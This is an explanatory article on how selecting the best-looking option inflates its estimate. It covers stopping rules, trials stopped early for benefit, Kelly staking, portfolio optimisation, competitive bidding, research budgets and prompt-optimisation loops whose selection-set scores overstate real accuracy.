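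An abnormally high score can have the opposite effect, because BEACON stops earlier when the best score is far above the average. As a safeguard, it replaces extremely low scores with the average, but it leaves extremely high ones unchanged. This works well if the high scores are genuine. If the reward model, like the scoring program that sometimes malfunctioned, occasionally gives a bad answer an enormous score, the search will end on that answer. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors in the reward model could make the method stop at the wrong time.

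In their tests, stopping early lowered accuracy only slightly. On mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5-7B got 54.0% right with an average of 6.5 answers per problem, compared with 55.2% when it always wrote 32. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from overestimating the best answer so far.

### Stopping when an estimate reaches a target

Many agents use a simpler rule and stop as soon as an estimate reaches a target. The third agent in the table in effect has a target of 2. The estimate that ends its search averages 2.64, but the option it accepts is worth 1.32 on average. Only 18% of the options it accepts are worth 2 or more. This is the satisficer's curse again, because an estimate that reaches the target has usually been raised by chance error.

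Stopping at the first estimate above a fixed target is reasonable, and the best policy in the table does the same. The mistake is to assume that the chosen option's true value also meets the target. An agent that insisted on an expected true value of at least 2 would have to wait for an estimate of 4, which would take more than 400 candidates. Since each candidate examined subtracts 0.05 from the agent's net return, it would do better to accept less.

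If the agent knows the prior, the number of earlier failures doesn't affect how much it should trust the estimate that finally succeeds. But if it doesn't know how hard the problem is, a long run of failures suggests that good answers are rare and that the eventual success is more likely to be an error. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a language model solves a problem half the time, 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 49% if it solves the problem only 5% of the time.

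Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematical solutions that had passed a checker. Human experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Language models acting as judges found the same trend but missed many of the errors, judging only 13% or 24% of the solutions in the last group wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had shown that such errors limit how much a model can gain by trying again until its program passes the tests. They found that the best number of attempts is often below ten when a wrong program does harm.

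According to *Conformal Thinking* (2026), the standard way to stop a language model's step-by-step reasoning is to end it the first time a confidence score exceeds a threshold. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97. On a set of olympiad problems, even the strictest thresholds often stopped the model too soon, and on a set of science questions, failures became less common only when the method saved little computation. Random fluctuations in the score may not be the main cause, because confidence can be a poor guide to correctness even without them. In a simulation on mathematics problems, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that cutting off low-confidence chains of reasoning was no better than sampling fewer chains.

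A model with more chances to cross a threshold is more likely to cross it by luck, and some methods account for this. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) raises the threshold as the reasoning gets longer. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) accumulates evidence from every step while limiting the probability of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

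Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, tested a rising target on language models that searched for stock-trading strategies. The target was the best score expected from luck alone, given the number of strategies tried and the spread of their scores. The models reported no discovery in 36 of 37 searches with this target, but reported a strategy in all 16 searches without it. On later data, neither group's strategies had risk-adjusted returns statistically distinguishable from zero. A version that stopped once the target had stayed at or above the best score for several trials in a row also ended with no discovery, after 8 or 9 trials instead of about 100. Stopping early was right in this case because there was apparently nothing to find.

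The target rises with the number of trials, but it can also fall when a new strategy has an average score, because that reduces the measured spread. Gençay shows that this reduction usually outweighs the effect of one more trial. After 50 trials, an average strategy lowers the target by about 0.7%, so a search could get its best strategy so far accepted by trying many mediocre variations. Gençay's two defences are to set a minimum value for the spread and to never let the target fall.

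### Clinical trials stopped early

Researchers often analyse a clinical trial partway through and stop it if the new treatment already looks clearly better. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped for this reason with 424 matching trials that had not. The trials covered 63 medical questions, and reviewers who couldn't see the results judged which trials matched.

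The comparison used the *relative risk*, the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped ones would typically show a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that hadn't stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit.

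| Bad outcomes recorded in the stopped trial | Its relative risk, as a multiple of that in the other trials |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

Bassler and colleagues found that a formal stopping rule made no significant difference once they accounted for the number of outcomes. But checking often without one is worse. If researchers test a useless treatment at the usual 5% level after each of ten equal batches of patients, they have about a 19% chance of getting at least one significant result. Hughes and Pocock (1988) simulated heart trials in *Stopping rules and estimation problems in clinical trials* and found that continuous checking of this kind caused dramatic bias.

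Several statisticians objected that comparing stopped trials with completed ones exaggerates the problem, because a trial's own results determine which group it belongs to. Suppose a treatment has a true benefit of 1, the halfway estimate has a noise standard deviation of 1, and researchers stop if that estimate exceeds 2. About 16% of trials stop, with an average estimate of 2.53. The rest had slightly low halfway estimates on average, so their final estimates average 0.86. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* describes the same pattern. Comparing 2.53 with 0.86 overstates the error, but averaging all the trials, weighted by number of patients, gives exactly 1. Schou and Marschner also found that pooled results that include stopped trials are "essentially unbiased", according to *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*.

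When Bassler and colleagues included the stopped trials in the comparison group, the ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.85. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, though they argue that it may understate the exaggeration, because journals favour positive results and an apparent success can discourage further trials.

An exaggerated effect doesn't show that stopping was wrong. In a letter about the study, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming (2010) accept that trials stopped for benefit tend to overestimate it, but point out that statisticians can correct the estimate afterwards. They argue that the bias should matter little in deciding whether to stop, since continuing could leave patients on a worse treatment just to measure more precisely how much worse it is. In another letter, Korn, Freidlin and Mooney describe a trial of radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus that stopped after only 90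 patients. Three years later, 30% of those who received radiotherapy were alive and none of the others were.

Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, of which about 47,000 stopped at a single halfway analysis. In those trials, the median observed reduction in risk was 55%, while the median true reduction was 39%. Fewer than 1% of the treatments in the stopped trials were harmful, partly because the simulation assumed that only 5% of all treatments were. Raising the threshold of evidence for stopping from 2 to 3 standard errors reduced the typical overestimate only from 15.7 to 14.5 percentage points. Waiting for more outcomes helped far more, and about 250 were enough to keep the overestimate below 5 points.

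The size of the benefit can still determine whether stopping is right. Replying to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori argue that doctors need accurate estimates when other treatments exist or when the new one has serious harms or costs. Severe side effects may be worth accepting for a 55% reduction in risk but not for a 39% reduction.

### Checking the incumbent before stopping

An agent can also evaluate its incumbent again before it stops. In the table's example, an agent that shrinks its estimates is indifferent between stopping and continuing when its incumbent's estimate is 1.53 before shrinking, because both have an expected value of 0.77. Suppose a second, independent estimate of the incumbent reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05, the same as examining a new candidate. The agent can then stop if the combined evidence is better than before and continue searching otherwise. Having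 this choice adds 0.16 on average, three times that reduction, whereas a new candidate would add only about 0.05.

A second estimate is most useful when the decision is close. If the incumbent's first estimate is 3, checking it again gains less than 0.01, because the agent will almost certainly keep it anyway. Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana (2017) note in *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms* that averaging several evaluations of each candidate is a common way to handle noise. But this uses effort on candidates that the agent will reject. Checking only candidates whose estimates are close to the stopping point takes less effort. In a program that repeatedly modifies itself, it can also keep the program from rejecting better candidates because of an incumbent's luckily high estimate.

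*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used two search methods to design reward signals for training other programs, then rechecked the three best designs from each method under ten new random conditions. All three designs from the more sophisticated method scored lower than before, and its best one, which had first scored 0.707, fell behind a design that scored 0.596 on the second evaluation. The drop fits the optimizer's curse. However, all three designs from a purely random search scored higher the second time, which the curse doesn't explain. The new conditions may simply have been different.

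The benefit also shrinks if the second evaluation repeats the errors of the first. If half of the noise variance comes from a shared error, the second evaluation is worth 0.11 instead of 0.16. If all of it does, the agent loses 0.05 and learns nothing. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

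Asking more judges can even make an accepted answer less reliable. Suppose half of all wrong answers pass a judge 60% of the time and the other half never do, while correct answers pass 90% of the time. One judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers, but a majority vote of many judges accepts about 50% of them, along with nearly all the correct ones. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 75% to 67%. Iyengar proves that this happens whenever voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This condition held for real judges on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

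## How does the overestimate misdirect a budget?

An agent with money or computing time to allocate must decide which options to fund and how much to give each. Thorp (1997), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, treats these as separate problems, because a gambler must both find favourable bets and know how much to stake on them. An inflated estimate can lead the gambler to choose the right bet but stake far too much on it.

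### Order or size

If a foundation can fund three of the ten plans from the earlier batch, and every plan costs the same, it needs only their ranking. Shrinking the top scores from 84, 72 and 65 to 56.8, 54.4 and 53 doesn't change which three plans rank highest.

When plans differ in cost, correcting the overestimate can change which one is the better buy. If the top plan costs $12,000 and the third $10,000, the top plan offers more points per thousand dollars by raw score (7.0 versus 6.5), but the third offers more by posterior mean (5.3 versus 4.7).

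A foundation that divides its money among the three plans in proportion to their value also relies on the size of the estimates. Using the raw scores, it would give 38% to the top plan and 29% to the third. Using the posterior means, it would give them 35% and 32%. If the prior mean were zero, shrinkage would multiply every estimate by the same factor and the split would not change. But the foundation would still spend too much overall if it based its total budget on the return it expected.

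| Rule | What it uses | Effect of raw estimates when all are equally precise |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the three best projects of equal cost | Order | None |
| Fund the projects with the most value per dollar | Ratio of value to cost | Can favour the wrong projects |
| Split a fixed sum in proportion to value | Ratios between values | Usually too much for the leader, unless the prior mean is zero |
| Set the total by the expected return | Size | Total too large |
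| Decide how much to pay for one option | Size | Price too high |

Selecting by rank alone also helps when the quality of the candidates changes without the agent noticing. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, simulated selecting ten candidates from 100. Taking the ten highest scores captured 96% of the quality that a selector with perfect knowledge would have obtained, however far the average had drifted. With a minimum score set in advance, the figure fell from 85% to 64% as the average drifted, mostly because places stayed empty. The drawback of filling a fixed number of places is that a weak group gets as many as a strong one.

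### How much to stake

Suppose an investor repeatedly stakes a share $f$ of its wealth on a bet. The bet's *edge* $m$ is its average profit per dollar staked, and $v$ is the variance of that profit. For small stakes, wealth grows at an average rate of about

$$f m - \frac{f^2 v}{2}.$$

The second term accounts for the growth lost to fluctuations. A gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves the investor 1% poorer. Growth is highest, at $m^2/2v$, when the stake is $m/v$, which gamblers call the Kelly criterion.

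If the investor estimates the edge at $c$ times its true value and therefore stakes $f = cm/v$, the growth rate is $2c - c^2$ times the maximum.

| Estimated edge, as a multiple of the true edge | Growth the investor expects, relative to the best possible | Growth it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 225% | 75% |
| 2 | 400% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 625% | −125% |

An investor who overestimates the edge by half gets 75% of the best possible growth, and one who estimates it at twice its true value gets none. Underestimating by half reduces growth by the same amount as overestimating by half, but an investor who underestimates can at worst miss the whole gain, while the loss from overestimating has no such limit. Selection also makes overestimates more likely.

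The formula is an approximation. For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the best stake, calculated exactly, is 20%. Staking 30% gives 73% of the maximum growth, and staking 40% slowly loses money. The approximation can fail badly for larger bets, and *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives an example in which the approximation leads to the stake with the lowest growth.

In *The Axiomatic Trader*, Li (2026) analyzes a trader who can take either side of a bet and whose edges are scattered around zero. Staking the full amount implied by the raw estimates loses money on average whenever the noise variance exceeds the prior variance. The best policy is to stake only a fraction $a$ of that amount, where $a$ is the shrinkage factor.

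Picking the best-looking bet doesn't change that fraction, but it increases the average loss from overstaking. Suppose even-money bets have edges with a standard deviation of 2% and the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 4%, so $a$ is 0.2. A trader who stakes the full amount implied by the raw estimate loses an average of 0.06% of its wealth on a randomly drawn bet and 0.16% on the best-looking of ten. If it staked a fifth of that amount on the best-looking bet, it would gain about 0.01% on average.

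Li also warns that shrinking the estimate and staking a fraction make the same correction, so a trader should do only one. If this trader did both, it would stake a fifth of the right amount and get only 36% of the available growth.

### Staking less under uncertainty

In *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Baker and McHale (2013) hold the true probability of winning fixed, let the bettor's estimate of it vary, and look for the fraction $k$ of the Kelly stake that gives the best average result. Their methods for estimating $k$ outperformed the raw Kelly stake in a simulation and on tennis betting data.

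Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, recalculates one of their cases, an even-money bet that wins 70% of the time. If the estimated probability has a standard deviation of 0.2, the best fraction is about one half. At 0.05 it is nearly one. The growth formula gives almost the same answers. If the estimated edge has noise variance $e^2$, the average growth is

$$\frac{k m^2}{v} - \frac{k^2 (m^2 + e^2)}{2v}, \qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad k = \frac{m^2}{m^2+e^2}.$$

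The edge is 0.4 here and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 or 0.1, so $k$ is 0.5 or 0.94.

But this fraction depends on the true edge, which the bettor doesn't know. Using the estimate instead works badly after selection, and the more inflated the estimate is, the less useful it is for calculating its own correction. Suppose the true edge and the noise's standard deviation are both 0.1, and the bettor chose this bet because its edge looked like 0.25. The right fraction is 0.5, but the bettor calculates 0.86, stakes more than twice the best amount and loses money.

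A prior avoids this problem, and the bookmaker's odds can supply one. Morse shows that staking a fraction $k$ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full Kelly amount on a weighted average of two probabilities, with weight $k$ on the bettor's own estimate and $1-k$ on the probability implied by the odds. At even odds, a bettor who believes the chance of winning is 60% would stake 20% of their bankroll. Giving equal weight to the odds lowers the probability to 55% and the stake to 10%. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, describe a similar result for shares, in which the investor shrinks the expected return toward the safe interest rate.

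A passage in *Never Go Full Kelly* makes the Bayesian objection that uncertainty about the probability of winning is no reason to stake less. This is correct for a single bet, because expected growth is linear in that probability, so the best stake depends only on the probability's average over everything the bettor considers possible. The objection is compatible with Baker and McHale's result because their bettor starts from a raw estimate, while an accurate posterior mean already includes the correction.

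Bettors without a prior have less room to improve. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) considers a bettor facing roughly even odds who bets only when the estimate looks favourable, and then stakes the full Kelly amount. By the paper's formula, this bettor gets 76% of the best growth if the true advantage is twice the standard deviation of the estimate's error, but 24% if the advantage equals that standard deviation. This result proved hard to improve on in the paper's preliminary study.

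### Why portfolio optimisers favour overestimated assets

An investor with many assets faces the same problem. In Markowitz's mean-variance method, a program uses estimates of each asset's expected return, variance and correlation with the others to calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argues that the method's major problem is its tendency to "maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". The program puts the most money into assets with high estimated returns and low estimated risk, whose estimates are the most likely to be too favourable.

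Correlated assets make this worse. Suppose two funds each have a true expected return 4 percentage points above the interest rate, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.95. The best portfolio puts about half the investor's wealth in each and grows 2.1% a year faster than the interest rate. Suppose the investor instead estimates the returns at 5 and 3 points above the interest rate. Even with ten years of data, a 2-point error in the difference between the two returns would be typical.

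The program now has two nearly identical funds, one of which appears to earn more. It recommends holding 5.5 times the investor's wealth in that fund, and paying for this partly by borrowing shares of the other fund worth 4.5 times the investor's wealth and selling them. It forecasts extra growth of 7.1% a year, but the growth formula gives −2.9% with the true returns.

If the investor forbids selling borrowed shares, the program buys only the first fund, at 1.25 times the investor's wealth, and growth recovers to 1.9%. Michaud likewise recommends adding constraints and adjusting the inputs instead of giving up optimisation. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a proof by Jagannathan and Ma that, for portfolios chosen only to minimise risk, a ban on selling borrowed shares has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated covariances.

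The recovery in the example may also explain why opinions differ on how serious the problem is. The book chapter *Error Maximization* calls it a fallacy that optimised portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors, although it accepts that they hold too much of whatever the investor overestimates. Putting everything into one of two nearly identical funds gets the weights badly wrong but costs the investor little.

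DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 optimising methods on seven sets of market data against equal weighting, which puts the same amount of money in every asset. Many of the methods were designed to reduce estimation error, but none was consistently better on later data, whether judged by return relative to risk or by the amount of trading required. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that, for 25 assets with the properties of American shares, the optimisers would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting, and about 6,000 months for 50 assets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, replicated the study and found that equal weighting is still hard to beat.

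Equal shares ignore both the size and the order of the estimates, including any real information they contain about returns. An equal split can therefore beat the allocation that looks best on the estimates and still be far from the true optimum. An intermediate solution is to drop the least reliable inputs. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* reports that errors in expected returns do about ten times as much damage as similar errors in variances. According to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026), this difference led researchers to study the portfolio with the lowest risk, which needs no estimate of returns.

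An investor deciding how cautious to be can run into the same bias again. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, built portfolios of 40 assets from 100 observations, with an adjustable degree of caution. Some caution was better, but the portfolio with no caution always looks best on the data used to build it, because the program chose it for its performance on those data. Cross-validation, which holds back each part of the data in turn for testing, gave results that were too pessimistic, but the team's correction for the bias was accurate enough to find the best level of caution.

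*MemTrial* (2026) applies both kinds of protection to a language model that manages a portfolio. It pulls the model's allocation toward a conservative reference portfolio, and it uses the values assigned to past experiences only after testing whether they have predicted later results.

### Bidding against others

A bid is also a decision about how much to spend. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, introduced the winner's curse in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*. Oil companies were bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico and earning less than they had expected. Each company estimated how much oil lay under a tract, and the company with the highest estimate tended to win. So even if the estimates were right on average, a company's estimates for the tracts it won tended to be too high.

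In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) reports figures for the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope. The winning bids totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%. These gaps show how widely the bids varied, though Thaler cautions that they don't prove anyone bid irrationally.

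The results of the Gulf leases are less clear. One analysis of 1,223 leases found that they lost an average of $192,128 each and that 62% were dry. Another, with different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that the companies made a profit. But it also found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids, if their rivals' bids had stayed the same. The median bidder should have bid 68% of what it did.

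Arbuzov distinguishes the auction curse, in which many evaluators judge one item, from the optimizer's curse, in which a single agent judges many. The ten plans differ in value, so part of the leading plan's advantage is real. An oil tract contains the same oil whoever buys it, so when bidders are equally well informed, the highest estimate is the one with the largest upward error.

The two situations therefore need different corrections. Suppose ten companies estimate the value of one tract, each with a noise standard deviation of $10 million, and know almost nothing about it beforehand. A company whose estimate is $65 million has no reason to shrink it before the auction. But if it learns that its estimate was the highest of the ten, it should expect the tract to be worth only about $50 million. A single agent that had the same prior and chose the tract with the highest estimate from ten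 different tracts would need almost no correction, because its prior implies that the tracts differ enormously and it has already seen all ten estimates. A bidder hasn't seen its rivals' estimates and learns that they were lower only when it wins.

For the same reason, a bidder should allow more for overestimation when it has more rivals, unlike a single agent with a known prior. Thaler describes experiments in which people typically made a profit in groups of three to five bidders. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of $0.88 per auction, although careful bidding would have earned them $4.68.

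How much an overestimate costs also depends on the price paid. A company that pays much less than its estimate may still profit from a tract that turns out to be worth less than expected. Atlantic Richfield's rule was to bid about 30% of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*. Before adopting this rule, the company made the mistake that Li warns traders about. Geologists lowered the chance of success, geophysicists reduced the size of the targets, and Campbell took off roughly another 30%. Capen recalls that this made the bids so low that the company bought nothing.

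### Dividing computation among research leads

Suppose a research agent has 100 hours of computing time to divide between two leads. Lead A is a speculative idea with an estimated value of 3, and lead B is a well-tested one with an estimated value of 1. If A has the same prior and noise as the new option in the earlier example, and B has the same as the default, their posterior means are 0.6 and 0.8. Let progress on each lead equal its value times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The best split then gives each lead hours in proportion to the square of its value.

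| How the agent divides its time | Hours on A | Hours on B | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the higher raw estimate | 100 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Best split according to the raw estimates | 90 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Everything to the higher posterior mean | 0 | 100 | 8.0 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 9.9 |
| Best split according to the posterior means | 36 | 64 | 10.0 |

The naive split loses 18% of the possible progress, while equal shares lose 1%. If both estimates had been equally precise, shrinkage would not have changed the split, because the prior mean is zero.

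The damage can be greater when the agent chooses the total number of hours and pays for each one. The best number of hours to spend on a lead rises with the square of the lead's value, and the gain after costs follows the same $2c - c^2$ rule as the bet. An agent that estimates a lead at twice its true value therefore buys four times as many hours as it should, and their cost uses up the entire gain.

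Unlike a bidder, the research agent can change its mind as results come in. Suppose every ten hours of work on lead A produces another estimate, as noisy as the original but with an independent error. If these new estimates average 0.6, a naive agent's running average for A falls from 3 to 1.8 after ten hours and to 1.0 after fifty, which equals B's original estimate. Concentrating on an overestimated lead therefore produces the evidence that corrects the estimate, but here the correction takes half the budget. An agent that releases its hours in stages can then move the rest to B. An oil company, however, can't recover a winning bid and, according to Capen, may wait five to ten years to find out whether it paid too much.

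This correction applies only to leads that receive resources. Giving a few hours to lower-ranked leads lets the agent discover a good one that it underestimated, and with diminishing returns this reduces expected progress only slightly. For example, moving ten hours from B to A in the best split would reduce it by about 1%.

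## What happens when an AI system keeps the changes that score best on its own tests?

An AI system can also spend its computing time on improving itself. In the simplest version, a language model answers questions under a written instruction and also tries to write a better instruction. It repeats four steps:

1. The model reads its current instruction and a few questions that it got wrong, then writes several new versions.
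2. A program scores each version on the *selection set*, a small set of questions with known answers.
3. If the best new version scores higher than the incumbent, it replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
4. The model starts again from the surviving instruction, usually with the same selection set.

Under this rule, keep-if-better, the winner's inflated score becomes the standard that the next round's versions have to beat.

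### How far the scores exceeded real accuracy

Hu and Tang ran this loop with two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three tasks. In TREC the model sorts questions into 50 types, in Banking77 it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, and in GSM8K it solves school math problems. The loop started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question", and ran for 20 rounds with four rewrites in each. To measure real progress, they also scored instructions on 600 held-out questions.

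With 16 questions in the selection set, each question is worth 6.25 points. The measured difference between a rewrite and the current version then has a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 points, compared with 1 to 3 points for 256 questions.

In exploratory runs, the researchers scored every rewrite on the held-out questions. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites were better than the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would have replaced, depending on the model and task. On average, these later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, and using a stronger model to write them made little difference. The prior mean for a later rewrite's effect is therefore negative, so an agent that decides once should require a measured gain well above zero.

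Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before starting the main study's 336 runs. They used new held-out questions and took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows averages over eight runs of keep-if-better. The excess is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out score.

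| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the score on the small selection set rose 12.5 points, though accuracy hadn't improved. Part of the excess can come from a set of 16 questions that happens to be easy. But after the researchers subtracted the starting instruction's excess, the incumbents' scores in the second half of the runs were still too high by an average of 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 with 256.

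Using more selection questions reduced the excess in all four cases, although the reduction on Banking77 fell just short of statistical significance. Real gains increased only on TREC. The difference on GSM8K was within the noise, and Banking77 showed no real gain with either set.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, got nearly all of its improvement from its first rewrite, so the researchers restarted it from an already competent instruction. With 16 questions, it appeared to gain 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by only 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 questions, it appeared to gain 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and its held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. These results are exploratory because the researchers added half of the runs after seeing the first half.

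### The same pattern in two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang also tested two programs that developers use to improve instructions. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and write new versions of an instruction, and it returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start, then searches that pool. The table compares apparent and real gains over the starting instruction, with GEPA stopped after 2,250 scored answers.

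| Optimizer and task | Apparent gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Apparent gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, GEPA overstated its gain on TREC by 26.5 points, but the instruction it returned was about as good as the one it found with 256 questions. Because the budget was fixed, the smaller set let GEPA try 91 versions instead of 9, which may have made up for the less reliable scoring. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same pool with either set, so it had no such compensation, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. Its apparent gains of 11.2 and 12.1 points gave almost no hint of this difference. (GEPA's developers measured their published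 gains on separate test sets, so these figures don't contradict them.)

The loop can use its own records to correct some of the overstatement. Hu and Tang estimated a shrinkage factor from the scores of competing rewrites and applied it to each accepted change. With 16 questions, this cut the average overstatement of the total gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. But it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks, because the method can't detect errors shared by all the rewrites in a round. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias and required only a tenth of the loop's normal scoring. The typical error was still 5.7 points, nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2.

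Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving. Only 60% of the studies reported results on tasks that had played no part in selecting which changes to keep, and only 22% reran the full loop and tested the results independently.

### How a lucky incumbent blocks later changes

When the loop compares a rewrite with the incumbent on the same questions, both scores contain errors:

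$$\text{error in the measured gain} = \text{error in the rewrite's score} - \text{error in the incumbent's score}.$$

When the current version won partly by luck, its score overstates its quality, so every later rewrite looks worse by comparison. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*.

Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60% and the selection set has 16 questions. On average, the incumbent would answer about 10 correctly, but this time it answered 12. The table shows the chance that a single rewrite beats each score, if the rewrite's errors are independent of the incumbent's.

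| True accuracy of the rewrite | Chance of beating 10 correct | Chance of beating 12 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (10 points better) | 66% | 25% |
| 50% (10 points worse) | 10.5% | 1.1% |

When the loop compares rewrites with the lucky score, it rejects most of the good ones and an even larger share of the harmful ones. Whether this helps depends on how common each kind is. If nine in ten rewrites are harmful, the loop loses an average of 0.29 points per rewrite when it uses the fair score and gains 0.15 when it uses the lucky one. If half are good, the average gain is 2.8 points with the fair score and 1.2 with the lucky one.

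Lock-in is weaker if a rewrite benefits from the same luck as the incumbent. Two versions of an instruction tend to get many of the same questions right, so if the incumbent happens to suit these 16 questions, its rewrites may too.

Some of Hu and Tang's results fit this account. Their statistical model, which assumes that each decision uses new questions, predicted that changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions would look 9.0 points better than they were. The actual average was 9.1, although the prediction was several points off for individual tasks. Changes accepted later had to beat an incumbent that had already won on the same questions. For these, the model predicted 9.7 points, but the actual figure was 5.2. An inflated score for the incumbent would produce such a reduction.

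They also looked for good rewrites that the loop had missed. In the exploratory runs, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the second half. The share that had higher held-out scores than the incumbent fell only to 16%, which suggests that the loop was rejecting many improvements. But nearly all of these improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out comparison, so many may not have been real.

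Drawing new questions in every round prevents lock-in, because the current version can't keep a lucky score from an earlier round. On TREC with 64 questions, the loop accepted 33 changes over three runs when it drew new questions, compared with 16 when it reused them. However, its average real gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones. Lock-in may have been blocking mostly harmful changes. But the test covered only one task and three runs, and the loop with new questions also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. The study therefore doesn't show that lock-in caused the difference, or whether lock-in does more good than harm overall.

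### When reused questions understate an update

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, study the same subtraction in a simpler case. A developer scores several versions of a model on a set of questions, keeps the winner, and trains an update of it. The developer wants to know whether the update is better than the winner. The winner's inflated score makes the update look worse than it is, although that inflation is the reason usually given for testing the update on new questions.

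In studies of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B that inflected words or classified bank messages, luck raised the winner's score on the reused questions by 1.3 to 3.3 points. Only part of this excess remained after the update, so the reused questions understated the update's average gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

The test set used to choose a model can overstate that model's gain and understate the gain from a later update. Suppose the starting model is 60% accurate and also scores 60%. The winner is 62% accurate but scores 70%, and an update to the winner is 65% accurate but scores 66%. The winner seems to have gained 10 points when it gained 2, and the update seems to have lost 4 points when it gained 3.

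Reusing the questions also saves money, because the developer already has the winner's answers. With 256 new evaluations, it can compare the two models on 256 old questions but only 128 new ones, which both models must answer. Chen and Li prove that a developer using an exact significance test on the reused questions approves a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time, even if the competing models tend to make the same mistakes.

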